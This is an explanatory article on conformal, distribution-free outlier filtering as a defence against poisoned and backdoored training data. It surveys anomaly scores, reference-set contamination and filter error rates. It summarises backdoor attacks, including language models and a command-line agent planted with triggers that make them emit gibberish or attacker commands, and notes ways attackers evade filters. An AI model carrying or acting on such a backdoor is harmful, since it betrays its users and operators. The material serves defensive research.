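# Distribution-free outlier filtering for poisoned training data, and why class-conditional thresholds matter

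## Poisoned training data and what a distribution-free filter promises

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds examples to the training set, or alters examples already in it, so that the trained model behaves in a way the attacker wants. Each added or altered example is called a poisoned sample. Attackers can do this because most developers get some of their data from others. They scrape text and images from the public web, where anyone can post, and buy examples from outside contractors.

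Distribution-free outlier filtering is one defence against poisoned training data. Before training, the defender scores how unusual each example in the untrusted data (the inspected set) looks. The defender then ranks each score against the scores of trusted examples (the reference set) and removes the examples that rank too high. The method is called distribution-free because it doesn't assume the data follow a particular distribution. Its statistical guarantee limits how much clean data the defender loses, but doesn't cover how much poison the filter catches.

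### A backdoor in a road-sign detector

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) created the standard example of poisoned training data in *BadNets*. They started with 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three groups: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign in the copies, and relabelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then trained a detector on the original images and the altered copies together.

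On ordinary images the detector averaged 89.3% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for one trained without the poisoned data. It classified stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified the sign in the photo as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

This behaviour, which appears only when the input carries the attacker's signal, is called a backdoor. The yellow square is the trigger, the speed-limit group is the target class, and 90.3% is the attack success rate. Average accuracy dropped only slightly, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%. The target class lost the most accuracy with this sticker and with the two others the researchers tried.

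### Kinds of poison

Indiscriminate poisoning makes the model worse at everything. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls it availability poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In an early example it cites, researchers generated spam emails containing long runs of words that appear in legitimate mail, and a filter trained on those emails mistook more legitimate mail for spam. Developers can usually spot such an attack in their ordinary performance figures because the damage is large.

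In label flipping, the attacker changes an input's label but not the input itself. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model but, according to NIST, may have to poison a large share of the training set to lower overall performance. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses label flipping as its example of broad damage and contrasts it with backdoors, which can leave accuracy on clean inputs high.

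Backdoor poison, as in the road-sign case, teaches a model to associate a trigger with a particular output. The simplest version changes both the input and the label, so a person who checked the labels would notice a stop sign labeled as a speed limit sign.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the input but the label stays correct. This suits settings where someone else does the labelling. For example, an attacker can submit a file to a malware-sharing platform, but antivirus engines label it. NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples to work. The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* concludes that defenders must look for these backdoors in the model's internal features or during training, because checking the labels reveals nothing wrong.

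These kinds of poisoning overlap because indiscriminate damage and backdoors are possible goals of an attack, while flipped labels and clean-label alterations are methods of achieving them. The method matters a good deal for filtering. A photograph of a cat labeled "dog" is an ordinary photograph, so a filter can flag it as unusual only if it takes the label into account.

Backdoors are the strongest reason to filter data before training, because they need little poisoned data and tests on clean inputs can miss them afterwards. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. With 250 poisoned documents in each training set, every model learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

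Later training on clean data may not undo the harm either. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the web text they used to train models from scratch, then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. The trigger was a file path containing "anthropic". On 92.7% of prompts with such a path, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. It never issued the command on a standard test set without the trigger, and its general benchmark scores before the clean training stages were within a point of an unpoisoned model's.

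### The score and the threshold

Filtering assumes that poisoned samples differ from clean ones. eCampusOntario's *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, a chapter of an open textbook, argues that they must, because manipulated samples that did not differ from the rest of the training data would have no influence on the model. That is plausible, but the filter may not measure the way in which they differ. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) tested two of its strongest attacks against a filter that discarded the 5% of training images farthest from the average of all training images. The filter removed no poisoned images in either test.

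The filter in this experiment, like any outlier filter, had two parts: an anomaly score and a threshold. The anomaly score measures how unusual a sample looks, with higher scores being more suspicious. Here it was the distance from the average image. The threshold is the score above which the defender removes a sample, and here it was set to remove the top 5%. The score was at fault, because 5% is a generous cut and discarding that share of the images at random would have caught 5% of the poison on average.

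Even with a good anomaly score, users must decide where to set the cut-off. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) point out in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that most anomaly detectors output only scores, and that users choose a cut-off by intuition or by looking at a plot. Users then don't know how often they will flag normal samples by mistake.

A common rule of thumb is to remove anything that scores more than three standard deviations above the mean. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, this removes about 0.13% of them, or about 67 of 50,000 clean samples. If they follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a long tail to the right, it removes 1.8%, or about 900 samples. Across all possible distributions, the loss can reach 10%. Basing the cut-off on a different distribution still requires a guess about the shape of the scores. For example, NIST describes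 a network-security defence that used the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal.

Alternatively, the defender can score a set of trusted samples, sort the scores, and set the cut-off at a chosen position in the list. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) did this with a small amount of trusted data. It trained one outlier detector for each class and set the cut-off at a percentile of the trusted scores, which controlled what fraction of genuine points the filter should keep. The procedure doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve, but it does assume that the trusted data resembles the clean part of the inspected set.

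### Exchangeability and the conformal p-value

That resemblance is called exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random variables as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Less formally, the sequence is equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pile, even though each draw affects the next.

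Filtering relies on the assumption that a clean inspected sample could swap places with any reference sample without changing the probabilities. This holds if the defender draws the reference set at random from the same source as the clean inspected samples, but fails if, for example, the reference photographs all date from summer and the inspected ones from winter. Poisoned samples don't have to satisfy the assumption, and the defender hopes they won't.

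Given exchangeability, the defender can turn a score into a conformal p-value. With n reference samples, the p-value of an inspected sample is

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as the sample's) / (n + 1).

Suppose the nine reference scores are 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 2.2, 2.7, 3.4 and 5.0, and an inspected sample scores 3.1. Two reference scores, 3.4 and 5.0, are at least that high, so the sample's p-value is (1 + 2) / (9 + 1) = 0.3. Counting the new sample, three of the ten score at least 3.1, which is no reason to remove it. Another inspected sample scores 5.6, higher than all nine reference scores, so its p-value is (1 + 0) / 10 = 0.1.

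The added ones count the inspected sample among the ten and keep the p-value from being zero. They also explain what the p-value means, because a clean inspected sample is one of ten interchangeable samples and, ignoring ties, has exactly a one in ten chance of having the highest score.

Ranks discard how far apart the scores are. A sample scoring 560 would get the same p-value as the one scoring 5.6, which is 0.1, the smallest possible with nine reference samples. A defender needs about 740 reference samples to match the 0.13% loss that the three-standard-deviation rule achieves on normally distributed data. That rule needs fewer samples because it assumes a distribution, which lets the defender extrapolate beyond the data in hand.

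### What the guarantee covers

The defender picks a tolerated error rate, alpha, and removes every sample whose p-value is at or below it. If exchangeability holds and the defender did not use the reference samples to build the anomaly score, the filter removes a clean sample with probability at most alpha. This guarantee holds for any data distribution, any anomaly score, and a reference set of any size. At an alpha of 1%, a defender with 50,000 clean samples should expect to lose at most 500 of them.

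This guarantee holds only in expectation. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the probability is an average over all the reference sets a defender might have drawn. A real defender has just one set, and if it is an unlucky draw, the true loss can exceed alpha.

The guarantee covers only clean data, so how much poison the filter removes depends entirely on the anomaly score. If a defender uses random numbers as scores, the p-values are still valid and the filter removes at most 1% of the clean data, but it also removes only about 1% of the poison. An attacker who knows how the scores are computed can build poisoned samples that score low, so the filter removes even fewer of them.

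*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses suspected poison as the reference set for testing image–caption pairs. This bounds the chance of mistaking a poisoned pair for a clean one, but no longer bounds the loss of clean data. In the paper's experiments, the method lost 5.79% of clean pairs on average at the threshold that caught all the poison, but finding that threshold requires knowing which pairs are poisoned. The new bound also requires the suspected poison to be exchangeable with the rest of the poison. This is a strong assumption because the method selects the pairs whose image and caption disagree most, which are unlikely to be a random sample of the poison.

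*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves that a test can recognise an effectively poisoned dataset more often than guessing would. The result applies to whole datasets, so it is not enough for a defender who has to decide which samples to delete.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a filter with alpha at 1% inspects 10,000 samples, of which 100 are poison.

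| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Poisoned | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 159 | 9,841 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that the filter removes, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. The detection rate is the share of poisoned samples that it removes, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of removed samples that were poisoned, here 60 of 159, or about 38%. Of these three figures, alpha controls only the false positive rate.

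In this table, most of the samples removed at an alpha of 1% were clean. People often misread that alpha as meaning that 99% of removed samples are poison. Precision, the share of removed samples that are poisoned, falls further as poison gets rarer. With 10 poisoned samples in the 10,000 and the same two rates, the filter would remove about 100 clean samples and 6 poisoned ones, a precision of about 6%.

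The 40 poisoned samples that stay make up 0.4% of the retained data, down from 1%. Whether that is low enough depends on the attack, and possibly more on the number of poisoned samples than on their percentage. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for their backdoor and that 100 were not. A filter with a 60% detection rate would cut 250 documents to 100, but an attacker who expected such a filter could plant 625 so that 250 remained.

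### The order of the work

1. Choose an anomaly score under which poison is likely to stand out.
2. Assemble a reference set that is clean and exchangeable with the clean part of the inspected set.
3. Pick alpha and set the threshold, either one for the whole dataset or a separate one for each class.
4. Check the classes that have few reference samples, and the class the attacker may have targeted.
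5. Decide how much to remove, weighing the clean data lost against the poison that stays.
6. Test the filter on poison made to look normal, then train a model on the retained data and measure the attack success rate.

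## Choosing an anomaly score

A conformal threshold uses only the ranks of the scores, so two scores that put the samples in the same order, such as a distance and its square or logarithm, produce the same filter. The limit on how many clean samples the filter removes holds for any score, so the choice of score affects only how much poison the filter catches.

Researchers often grade a score by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random scores have an AUC of 50%, and a score with an AUC of 20% would work fairly well if reversed. The AUC can overstate how well a score works for filtering, because a filter with a small alpha uses only the top of the ranking. Suppose every poisoned sample scores above 97% of the clean samples and below the other 3%. The AUC is 97%, but a filter with alpha at 1% catches none of the poisoned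 samples.

Most scores are computed from a neural network's activations rather than from raw pixels or words. The defender runs each sample through the network and records the activations at an inner layer, a list of numbers called a feature vector (h below). Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) also tried their score on raw images in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* and found the signal too weak. The signal is stronger in feature vectors because a network trained on poisoned data learns to amplify the trigger, which is strong evidence for the target class.

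### Distance to the class centroid

The simplest score is the distance from a sample to the average of its class:

s = ‖h − μ‖

Here μ is the centroid, the mean feature vector of the samples with the same label. A cat labelled "dog" can score high because its features are far from the dog centroid. Computing the centroid from trusted samples prevents poisoned samples from shifting it.

Distance from the class centroid treats all directions alike, which suits a class whose points form a single round cluster. If a "pets" class contains separate clusters of cats and dogs, the centroid falls between them, and poisoned examples near it get lower anomaly scores than any clean example.

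### Nearest neighbours and local density

The distance from a sample to its k-th nearest neighbour is another score, and it requires no assumption about the shape of the class. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. The poisoned images shared a trigger, so their features formed a tight clump far from those of the clean images.

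They measured distances within random batches of 1,024 images, with k set to 16. When 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a poisoned image has about a 90% chance of being the only one in its batch. In that case, its sixteenth-nearest neighbour is a distant clean image. The AUC was 99.75% with a small patch as the trigger and ResNet-50, a standard image network.

As the share of poison in a batch rose, poisoned images' distances to their neighbours shrank sharply, because those neighbours were other poisoned images. A defender can avoid this by looking for neighbours only among trusted samples. This requires a second trusted set for calibration, since a trusted sample that served as its own neighbour would score too low.

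Clean samples in sparse regions also have distant neighbours. The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing a sample's neighbour distance with those of its neighbours. Huang and colleagues used a simplified version:

s = average, over the k nearest neighbours o, of d(h) / d(o)

where d is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. If d is 6 for a sample and 2, 3 and 3 for its three neighbours, the ratios are 3, 2 and 2, and the score is about 2.3. A score near 1 means the sample's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours' surroundings.

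The correction helped in some tests and hurt in others. On the patch trigger, it raised the AUC slightly, to 99.86%. On a different image network, a vision transformer, with a trigger blended across the whole picture, it lowered the AUC from 99.68% to 88.43%. When the attacker left the captions unchanged, both scores had an AUC of only about 70% on the transformer, although that attack succeeded only 19% of the time.

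Huang and colleagues also found a backdoor that nobody seems to have planted. Near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, which appeared 798 times with the same caption, were among the most unusual images in CC3M, a public dataset of web images. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger from a publicly released model trained on a related dataset, and the trigger made the model match 98.92% of test images to the cake caption's meaning.

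### Spectral signatures and SPECTRE

Tran and colleagues looked for a single direction that the poisoned samples share. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network on the inspected set and collect the feature vectors for one label.
2. Subtract their mean, m, from each vector.
3. Find v, the top singular vector of the centred features, which is the direction in which they vary most.
4. Score each sample by its squared projection on that direction, s = ((h − m) · v)².

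If a share ε of the class is poisoned and the poisoned mean lies a distance D from the clean mean, the gap adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance in the direction between the means. If D is large enough, v points close to that direction. Tran and colleagues prove that a cut-off on this score can separate the two groups, with an error below ε in each, if D² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. The required gap grows as poison becomes rarer, from about 8σ at 10% poison to about 24σ at 1%.

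The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training images each. In one attack on the bird class, 500 poisoned images produced an attack success rate of 89.8%. The filter left seven of them, and retraining brought the rate down to 1.5%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained on clean data. With 250 poisoned images, the filter left 57. In both cases it removed 1.5 times as many images as the attacker had added, but a real defender wouldn't know how many had been added.

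The direction of greatest variance may have nothing to do with the poison. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that the spectral filter failed on a simple one-pixel trigger when the attacker added about 64 to 256 poisoned images. The filter deleted clean images and kept the poison, so the retrained model was more vulnerable than one trained with no filter. An attacker could also hide larger amounts of poison by splitting it between two pixels.

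SPECTRE first reduces the features to fewer dimensions. It then estimates the mean and covariance of the clean data with a method that limits the influence of outliers, and uses them to rescale the features so that clean data varies equally in every direction. This is called whitening. A gap that lay in a low-variance direction now stands out. With w for a whitened feature vector, the score is

s = wᵀQw / trace(Q), where Q = exp(c(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1))

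S is the covariance of all the whitened data, including the poison, ‖S‖ is its largest eigenvalue, and I is the identity matrix. The constant c sets how heavily the score weights the directions with the most variance. When c is zero, the score is the average squared coordinate, and as c grows, it approaches the squared projection on the top direction alone. With 250 poisoned images divided between two pixels, filtering with c = 4 left 30 of them, compared with 69 and 97 at the two extremes.

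The proof that SPECTRE estimates the covariance accurately assumes that clean features are normally distributed. A rank-based threshold on the same score doesn't need that assumption, although the score may catch less poison if the features aren't normal.

*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) showed that the robust estimate is necessary by constructing a case in which filtering without whitening, or after whitening with an ordinary covariance estimate, doesn't reduce the share of poison. The original spectral score is still used, however. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies it to federated learning, in which many parties train a model without pooling their data.

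Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, also look for a shared direction, but first remove what trusted data can explain. From each inspected sample's feature vector, they subtract the closest weighted average of trusted feature vectors from the same class. They then look for a direction in which many of the remainders in a class shift together, and score each sample by its projection on that direction.

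With 30 trusted images per class, SCR caught more than 99.5% of the poison on average in each of three image datasets and removed less than 2% of the clean data. It caught more poison than SPECTRE, even though the researchers gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images. The main comparison covers only attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time, and SCR assumes a single target class.

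### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, started from the idea that a network can give clean and poisoned samples the same label for different reasons. It labels a real speed-limit sign using that sign's features, but gives a poisoned stop sign the same label based on stop-sign features plus the trigger. They took the activations of the last hidden layer for each class, reduced them to a few dimensions, and split them into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. Poisoned samples landed in a different cluster from the clean ones more than 99% of the time.

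K-means produces two clusters even when a class contains no poison, so the defender needs a further check. In the researchers' tests, clean classes split roughly in half, while poisoned classes split into a large cluster and a small one. K-means also doesn't rank the samples, which a conformal threshold requires. To get a ranking, a defender could score each sample by how much closer it lies to the small cluster's centre than to the large one's.

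### Loss and gradients

A trained classifier assigns a probability p to a sample's given label. The usual training loss is −log p, which is high when p is low.

Samples with flipped labels tend to have high loss. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger, 2021) trains a classifier on the inspected set, removes the samples whose labels the classifier gives the lowest probability, and repeats. It stops training early so that the classifier doesn't memorise the wrong labels. The method relies on a clean majority, and the paper tests it with up to 10% poison.

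Backdoor poison often has unusually low loss, because a fixed trigger is easier to learn than the varied appearance of a real class. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks in turn. In every case the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, and for six attacks the average loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data.

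Li and colleagues warned against deleting the samples with low loss. Even when poisoned images have low loss on average, some can have high loss and escape deletion, and some attacks still work with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. After about 20 passes through the training data, many clean images have low loss too. Li and colleagues instead isolated the 1% of samples with the lowest loss and used them to make the model unlearn the backdoor.

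*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) introduces HARVEY, a much better filter based on low loss. HARVEY trains a model on the inspected set and selects the half of the data with the lowest loss, which contains a higher share of poison. It then trains a new model on that half while making it unlearn the rest, splits the data again, and repeats. As the model specializes in the backdoor, the gap between poisoned and clean losses widens. HARVEY then uses a model from an early round to recover clean images of the target class that the specialized model had grouped with the poison.

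On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, HARVEY caught an average of 99.7% of the poison across six attacks. Training on the remaining data cut the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 0.85%. Against the BadNets attack, HARVEY caught all 5,000 poisoned images but also discarded about 4,000 of the 45,000 clean ones, a precision of 56%. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.8% to 93.3%. HARVEY uses no reference set, so nothing limits in advance how much clean data it discards.

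Zhao and Wressnegger attribute part of their success to replacing the usual loss with one proportional to 1 − p, whose fixed range allows a fixed cut-off at the midpoint. A rank-based filter would gain nothing from this change on a given model, because both losses fall as p rises and so give the same ranking of samples.

Low loss is a poor signal in some other settings. When Huang and colleagues used it on CLIP, its AUC for the patch trigger was 27.9%, so the poisoned images usually had higher loss than the clean ones. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) found that when developers train only the last part of an existing network, many clean samples have losses as low as those of poisoned samples.

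Concentrating the poison, as HARVEY does, could also backfire. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that fine-tuning on a few poisoned examples alone sometimes fails to plant a backdoor, while mixing in similar clean examples plants it reliably.

A related score uses the gradient of the loss, which shows how a sample would change the model during training. For a standard classifier, the gradient's length at the output layer shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1, so the length alone gives much the same information as the loss. The direction adds information because samples with the same trigger tend to change the model in similar ways. Among other recent detectors, *RPP* (2026) scores stability, and *TraceGuard* (2026) scores the agreement between rankings on different features.

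### Poison that looks too typical

Distances can mislead in the same way as losses. Beta poisoning is an attack meant to lower overall accuracy. The attacker blends samples of one class into new samples that are as typical of that class as possible, then labels them as another class. The poisoned samples therefore cluster tightly near the mean of the class they were blended from.

Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, based four defences on this pattern. The first flags samples whose average distance to their neighbours is small, and the second flags samples that lie too close to the other class's mean. Both removed all the poison and no clean data on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The third, which clusters the distances to the other class's mean, did nearly as well. The fourth compares the majority label among a sample's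 near neighbours with the majority label among a larger group of neighbours, and only 55% of what it removed from MNIST was poison.

These were easy tests. Each task had only two classes, such as aeroplanes and ships, and 20% of the data was poisoned. The researchers also chose the thresholds that gave the best accuracy, which requires knowing which samples are poisoned. For the neighbour-distance defence, only thresholds between about 3 and 5 worked well.

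A filter that removed the samples with the most distant neighbours would have kept this poison and deleted unusual clean images instead. On CLIP, however, distant neighbours identified the poison. The amount of poison explains much of the difference. Gulciftci and Gursoy averaged over the nearest 10% of the data, so with 20% poison, a poisoned sample's neighbours could all be poisoned too. On CLIP, a batch rarely contained more than one poisoned image.

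A defender who doesn't know which end of the ranking to suspect can test both. Removing samples whose p-value at either end is at or below alpha/2 still removes at most a fraction alpha of the clean data on average. However, the cut-off at each end is stricter than in a one-sided test, so the filter catches less poison if only one end contains any.

### Distances in high dimensions

Distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the clean feature vectors have 4,096 independent coordinates, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Clean samples then lie about 64 from the centroid, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Poison that shifts one coordinate by 5 raises a sample's typical distance by only about 0.2, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Measured along that coordinate alone, the same shift is five standard deviations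 and easy to detect.

Real features are correlated, so the problem is usually milder than this. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues still reduced the dimensions before clustering, and Müller and colleagues cited the problem as a reason to use label probabilities instead of distances. Hayase and colleagues warn that keeping too few dimensions can discard the direction that separates poisoned from clean data, while keeping too many can ruin the covariance estimate.

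### Training on one set and not the other

Many of these scores come from a model trained on the inspected set. That model has fitted the clean inspected samples but not the reference samples. If the defender uses it to score both sets, the scores of these two groups are not exchangeable, even if the samples came from the same source.

The damage depends on whether the defender treats low or high loss as suspicious. Suppose 1% of the reference samples have a loss below 0.001, but 20% of the clean inspected samples do because the model has memorised them. A low-loss filter with alpha set to 1% would remove 20% of the clean data. A high-loss filter would remove too few samples, including too few of any poisoned samples the model had memorised.

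SCR has this flaw. Yang and colleagues train their network on the inspected set alone and then compute features for both sets. They also reconstruct each inspected sample from all 30 trusted samples of its class, but each trusted sample from only the other 29. Their low false positive rate suggests that the mismatch did little harm, but that rate is an average and could be much higher in some classes. SCR removes samples only from the classes it has singled out, so if it singles out one class in ten, a 1% false positive rate overall means losing about 10% of the clean samples in that class.

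One remedy is to score both sets with a model trained on neither, such as an existing network or one trained on a separate trusted set. This can lose the signal. As Li and colleagues note, low loss identifies backdoor samples only once the model has learned them, and a model trained on neither set has never learned the trigger. It can still catch a stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign, because the label looks wrong. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues also used this approach as one of their checks on a suspicious cluster, retraining the network without the cluster and looking at whether it assigned those samples to another class. The check gives little evidence of clean-label poison, because the labels look right.

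Cross-fitting keeps more of the signal. The defender pools the reference and inspected samples, splits the pool at random into, say, five parts, and scores each part with a model trained on the other four. The defender should compare each inspected sample only with reference samples in the same part, because different models may produce scores on different scales. With 1,000 reference samples, each comparison uses about 200, so the smallest possible p-value rises from about 0.1% to 0.5%.

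Each of the five models trains on about four-fifths of the poison, and a backdoor learned from those samples should also respond to the trigger in the rest. Cross-fitting can fail when the attacker has added barely enough poison, because each model sees only part of it. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were too few. Splitting the data into five parts would leave about 200 of the 250 for each model, but splitting it into two would leave only about 125, which is not far above 100.

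The defender can also train one model on both sets together, as long as the training doesn't distinguish between them. Swapping a clean inspected sample with a reference sample then leaves the training data unchanged, so their scores stay exchangeable even though the reference samples helped build the score. All the poison stays in the training data, and the defender trains only one model. But the model can now memorise every clean sample as well, so a low-loss score works only if the defender stops training before the clean losses fall as low as the poison's.

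## Assembling the reference data

A reference set must contain no poison and must resemble the clean part of the inspected set, with the same sources and the same mix of classes. It must also share no samples with the data used to build the anomaly score, and be large enough for the defender's chosen alpha.

Reference data should be clean and should resemble the data being filtered, but these two requirements often conflict. A company that photographs road signs itself knows its photos are clean, but the cameras, countries and weather may differ from those in the web photos it wants to filter. A random sample of the web photos would match them better, but it could include poisoned photos. If 1% of the web photos are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one.

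Keeping the reference samples out of the score is easier. The defender splits the trusted data at random, builds the score on one part, and calibrates on the other.

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so an alpha of 1% needs at least 99 reference samples. Small reference sets also make the p-values coarse. With 80 samples, the two lowest p-values are 1.2% and 2.5%, so a filter with alpha set at 2% removes only 1.2% of the clean data, and less poison than it would if it could use the full 2%.

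Published defences assume very different amounts of clean data. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) assumes about ten samples per class, and Yang and colleagues used 30. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) lists several defences that need 100 or 1,000 samples in total, and one, De-Pois, that by default needs 20% of the training data, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. With ten classes, ten samples per class are just enough for a single cut-off with alpha at 1%, but far too few for a separate cut-off in each class.

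### Checking samples by hand

Manual inspection is an unreliable way to get clean data because people are poor at spotting clean-label poison, which has altered inputs but correct labels. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected samples from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the clean-label poison.

A few missed poisoned samples can ruin some defences. In the same study, five defences that rely on clean data collapsed when less than 1% of that data was poisoned. One did worse than random after a single poisoned image got into its 100 clean ones.

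*GARD* (2026) found similar fragility in a defence that repairs backdoored image–caption models by training them on 20,000 clean images, 20 for each of 1,000 classes. With an entirely clean set, the attack success rate after the repair was 0.82%. Adding one image with the trigger and the target label raised it to 19.03%, and two raised it to 68.68%.

That defence trains on its clean images, so a poisoned one can reintroduce the backdoor. A conformal filter only counts how many reference samples score at least as high as the inspected one. Replacing one reference sample changes a p-value by at most 1/(n + 1), so a little contamination shifts p-values by a limited amount, and tends to shift them in one direction.

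### Poison in the reference set

With 1,000 reference samples and an alpha of 1%, the filter removes an inspected sample only if at most nine reference samples score at least as high. If ten of the 1,000 are poisoned and have very high scores, the filter keeps every inspected sample that scores below those ten, whether it is clean or poisoned, because at least ten reference samples score higher.

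Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, proved a general version of this. With n₀ clean and n₁ contaminated reference samples, they showed that

P(the filter removes a clean sample) ≤ α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F)

F is the expected share of contaminated reference samples that score at or below the cut-off. The limit on clean losses falls below α if F is less than 1 − α, meaning that more than a fraction α of the contaminated samples are expected to score above the cut-off. Any reasonable score should meet this condition against ordinary outliers.

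*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, a 2026 particle physics paper, reaches the same conclusion with a simpler argument. If contaminated samples tend to score higher than the clean ones they replace, they can only push p-values up. The paper calls this failing safe, which makes sense in physics, where the error to avoid is a false discovery. For a defender against poisoning, missed poison is usually the worse error, and contamination makes the filter miss more of it.

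The filter can miss most of the poison when the defender uses a random part of the inspected data as the reference set, because it then removes only about a fraction alpha of all the data. If 5% of the data is poisoned and alpha is 1%, the filter can remove at most about a fifth of the poison, even with a score that ranks every poisoned sample above every clean one.

### Spending a labelling budget

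One response to a contaminated reference set is to delete the samples with the highest scores, on the assumption that they are the contaminated ones. But some of them are clean, because clean data also has unusual samples. Deleting those makes the reference set look more uniform than clean data is, so the filter removes too much. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (Wang, 2026) describes such trimming as conditioning the reference set instead of purifying it.

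Bashari and colleagues proposed a more careful method, Label-Trim. People label only the highest-scoring reference samples, say the top 50. The defender deletes only those that turn out to be outliers, so the high-scoring clean samples stay in the reference set.

The researchers tested this with CIFAR-10 photographs as clean data and images from six other datasets, including handwritten digits and textures, as outliers. They set alpha at 1% and averaged the results over the six datasets. The table gives the false positive rate and the detection rate at three levels of contamination. Each detection rate is relative to the rate with the untreated reference set at the same contamination level.

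| Treatment of the reference set | False positives at 1% / 3% / 5% contamination | Relative detection at 1% / 3% / 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% / 0.5% / 0.4% | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Delete the highest scores unseen | 1.7% / 2.7% / 3.6% | 1.66 / 2.79 / 4.16 |
| Label the top 50, delete the outliers | 1.0% / 1.0% / 0.8% | 1.17 / 1.52 / 1.79 |
| Delete every outlier (needs perfect knowledge) | 1.0% / 1.0% / 0.9% | 1.17 / 1.55 / 1.96 |

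Fifty labels recovered most of the detection lost to contamination. Deleting the highest-scoring points without inspecting them removes up to 3.6 times as much clean data as the defender had agreed to lose, which is why it appears to detect the most. A defender willing to lose that much could have chosen a higher alpha instead.

The researchers also tried spending the 50 labels on a random part of the reference set and keeping only the samples confirmed as clean. With alpha at 1%, this filter detected nothing, because 50 reference samples can't produce a p-value below about 2%. The larger reference set was more useful, even with some contamination.

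Contamination matters less when alpha is larger, because the outliers then make up a smaller share of the tail that sets the cut-off. At 5% contamination, switching to a perfectly clean reference set nearly doubled detection when alpha was 1%, but raised it by only 45% when alpha was 3%.

The proof for Label-Trim requires at most α(n + 1) labels, so using 50 labels at α = 1% takes about 5,000 reference samples. The false positive rate can then exceed α by at most 1/(n₀ + 1), provided any outliers left in the reference set still tend to score high. In a test on tabular data, the false positive rate stayed below α even with more labels than the proof allows.

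A person could easily recognise these outliers, since a handwritten digit looks nothing like a photograph of a ship. Annotators who miss 86% of clean-label poison would leave most of it in the reference set, so the filter would stay too lenient.

Some defenders have a small trusted dataset and a large untrusted one. Bashari and colleagues leave open how to use the trusted set to clean the untrusted one safely. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) uses the trusted set for a more modest task, testing whether the contamination of a whole batch exceeds a chosen limit. In simulations with batches of 100, the best of these tests had a power near 1 with as few as 20 trusted samples. However, the contamination factor was 0.3, and a poisoned dataset may contain far less than 30% poison.

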